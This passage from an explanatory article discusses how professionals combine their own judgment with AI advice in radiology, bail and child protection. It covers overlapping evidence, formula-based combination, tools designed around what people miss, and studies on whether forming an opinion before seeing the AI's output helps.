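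Dividing cases may also become less useful as AI improves. The researchers estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best plan would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

Accountability is the main obstacle to letting algorithms decide some cases alone. Agarwal and colleagues note in the radiology paper that the diagnostic tools approved by American regulators typically support a clinician rather than operate by themselves. In the Colorado child-protection trial, state law barred the algorithm from making decisions alone. An institution that can't automate decisions can still withhold advice in cases where it tends to mislead, but it gives up the gains from automation, which made up much of the benefit in both studies.

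An institution may also disagree with its staff about aims. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) analyses an institution that must either act on an algorithm's prediction or leave the decision to someone who has private information and may have different goals. The institution should leave the decision to that person only if it would make the same choice given the same information. By this test, a judge's private information does not justify leaving the decision to them if fear of bad publicity would determine it anyway. Xu also finds that the most informative algorithm is not always the best one to provide.

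### Letting a formula do the adding

An institution can record the professional's judgment before she sees the algorithm's score, then combine the two opinions with a formula instead of separating them. If the formula's weights come from past cases in which both opinions and the outcome are known, they automatically account for evidence the opinions share.

The earlier example of the two flags shows how. In the middle case, the program repeated the doctor's flag for 85% of her true cases and 50% of her false alarms. The full record for a million people would look like this:

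| Who flagged the patient | Ill | Healthy | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 595 | 4,995 | 10.6% |
| Doctor only | 105 | 4,995 | 2.1% |
| Program only | 105 | 4,995 | 2.1% |
| Neither | 195 | 984,015 | 0.02% |

A hospital with this table can look up the answer for a new patient without estimating the overlap coefficient or multiplying likelihood ratios.

Collecting the data is the hard part. In a hospital's records of 10,000 people, both flags would appear for about six sick people and 50 healthy ones, so its estimate of 10.6% would be very rough. A regression needs fewer cases because it estimates only a few weights, but it may miss patterns that the table would show. Selective labels are also a problem in bail and child protection. The weights go out of date when the tool changes or staff start to work differently.

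The gain from using a formula to combine human and AI judgments varies. In the X-ray experiment, the best formula would have ranked patients somewhat better than the AI alone. In the fact-checking experiment, a formula that used people's answers and the AI's probabilities was right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing up the cases. But those people had already seen the AI's probability, so the experiment did not test having them record their judgment before seeing it.

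It may be better to ask professionals how far to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this and proves, in simplified models, that it gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The shop manager's complete forecast of 180 combines her knowledge of the festival with her poor estimate of ordinary demand, while her adjustment of 60 reflects only the festival.

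People may also start to exaggerate. A screener who learns that the formula gives her rating little weight might report 95% when she believes 70%. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky mention this risk when explaining why they left such systems out of their design.

If the formula's result is binding, the formula makes the decision and the professional only supplies one of its inputs. If the result goes back to her as advice, it includes her own opinion, so she has even more to double count. The result could instead go to someone else. In Allegheny, for example, a supervisor could receive one combined estimate in place of the screener's rating and the tool's score. The supervisor would still decide, but would depart from the estimate only because of something neither the screener nor the tool had considered.

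Breast screening already uses a simple version of this remedy with professionals. In many programmes, two readers assess each mammogram, and a further review, called arbitration, settles disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved independent human readings, and screening found about as many cancers as before, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. In an evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues, a similar change reduced the total number of human readings by 41% and raised arbitration by 11%.

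These programmes use a fixed rule rather than fitted weights, but testing it on real patients shows how well it works given whatever overlap exists. People also remain responsible for disputed cases. Arbitration can't help when both readers miss the same cancer, because there is no disagreement to review.

### Building the tool around what people miss

Developers normally train a program to be as accurate as possible on its own. They could instead train it to improve the decisions of the person who will use it. Training would then not reward the program for repeating what that person already knows, so she would have little evidence to count twice.

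In an example from the model of Amin and colleagues, a person who ignores overlap has a loss of 0.463 when helped by an AI with 130 cues, two-thirds of which she already has. By the same formula, her loss would be 0.444 with an AI that had only 25 cues, all of them new to her, because she would then be right to treat the AI as independent.

A tool that catches what a doctor misses could look poor when tested on its own. Suppose a radiologist catches 85 of 100 cancers. One program catches the same 85 and five others. A second catches only 40, but these include 12 of the 15 she misses. If she accepted every correct alarm, she would reach 90 with the first program and 97 with the second. A hospital or regulator that looked only at each program's own accuracy would choose the first. However, the second program couldn't replace her when she was away, and a full comparison would have to count its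 false alarms.

People also differ in what they miss, and *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that AI advisers must be personalised, and designed to maximise the value of their advice, to benefit experts reliably. Personalising a tool requires a record of each expert's unaided judgments. A busy radiologist could build up this record quickly, but a judge with few known outcomes could not. The record would also need updating as the expert learned from the tool. Asking a general-purpose model to look for what others have missed is easier, but was only partly successful in Byun and Wilder's forecasting test.

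A less ambitious approach leaves the program as it is and changes what appears on the screen. In the house-price experiment, highlighting where the predictions added information seemed to help, though the difference was small and the participants weren't professionals.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests why the display matters. In this study, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave a reason for any change. When they changed the classification, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Pointing out a missed finding gives a resident something new to check, whereas extra confidence based on trust may come from a program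 that reacted to the same features the resident had already seen.

The accountability rules mentioned so far would allow a tool that flags only what the professional has probably missed, since she still makes every decision. The risk is that a doctor takes the absence of a flag to mean that the patient is healthy, when the program may have detected a problem and not flagged it because she was likely to find it herself.

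### Does it help to read first?

Many hospitals could immediately start having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's, so that its suggestion can't influence what they first notice in the image. But a radiologist still has to combine her evidence with the AI's, and she can move her estimate in the wrong direction if she ignores the overlap. The child-protection teams in Douglas County formed a view before they saw the algorithm's score, and they still took a matching score as support for it.

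*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that participants in a radiology experiment who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Sticking to a first opinion limits the harm from double counting, but it also wastes any new information in the advice.

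Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, had eight radiologists look for prostate cancer in MRI scans, with biopsies to show who had it. In the first study, they diagnosed 75 patients, saw the AI's opinion on each and gave a final answer. At least a month later, they learned how well they and the AI had done, and then diagnosed 100 patients with the AI's opinion visible from the start. Fifty patients appeared in both studies:

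| Diagnosis of the 50 shared patients | Correct |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% |
| Own reading first, then the AI | 65.7% |
| AI shown first, after feedback | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 70.0% |

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Because the radiologists also got feedback before the second study, the comparison can't isolate the effect of order. In the first study, they disagreed with the AI on 30% of patients and changed their minds in only 20.4% of those cases. They were slightly more confident when they saw the AI first, but no more confident when they saw it second. Reading first took a median of 145 seconds per patient, compared with 116 when the AI came first.

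A first reading may be most valuable when several people judge the same case. In the first study, after the eight radiologists had seen the AI's opinion, their majority vote was right for 73.3% of the 75 patients and the AI for 69.3%. In the second study, the vote was right for 75% of the 100 patients and the AI for 76%. Radiologists who see the AI's opinion first may share more mistakes, which a vote can't correct. But the two studies had different patients, so comparing them can't confirm this.

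A 2026 mammography study in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, tested how wrong AI advice affects radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps showing the areas behind its recommendation. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

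| Radiologists followed the altered advice | AI alone | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| AI shown after their own reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |

The order made little difference, while the heatmaps roughly halved both rates. A heatmap may help a radiologist see whether the AI has flagged something new or a shadow she has already dismissed. However, the heatmaps seem to have come in the last phase, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a real product would be, so the rates don't apply to ordinary screening. The study measured how often people followed bad advice, which can happen even without double counting.

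Both studies tested professionals, but only in radiology. Any of the three fields could adopt the practice and still leave decisions to people, and a written first opinion also lets a reviewer see how the score changed it. The person has to form that opinion before seeing the score, so a judge who has already read the score in a pretrial report can't produce one by filling in a form afterwards.
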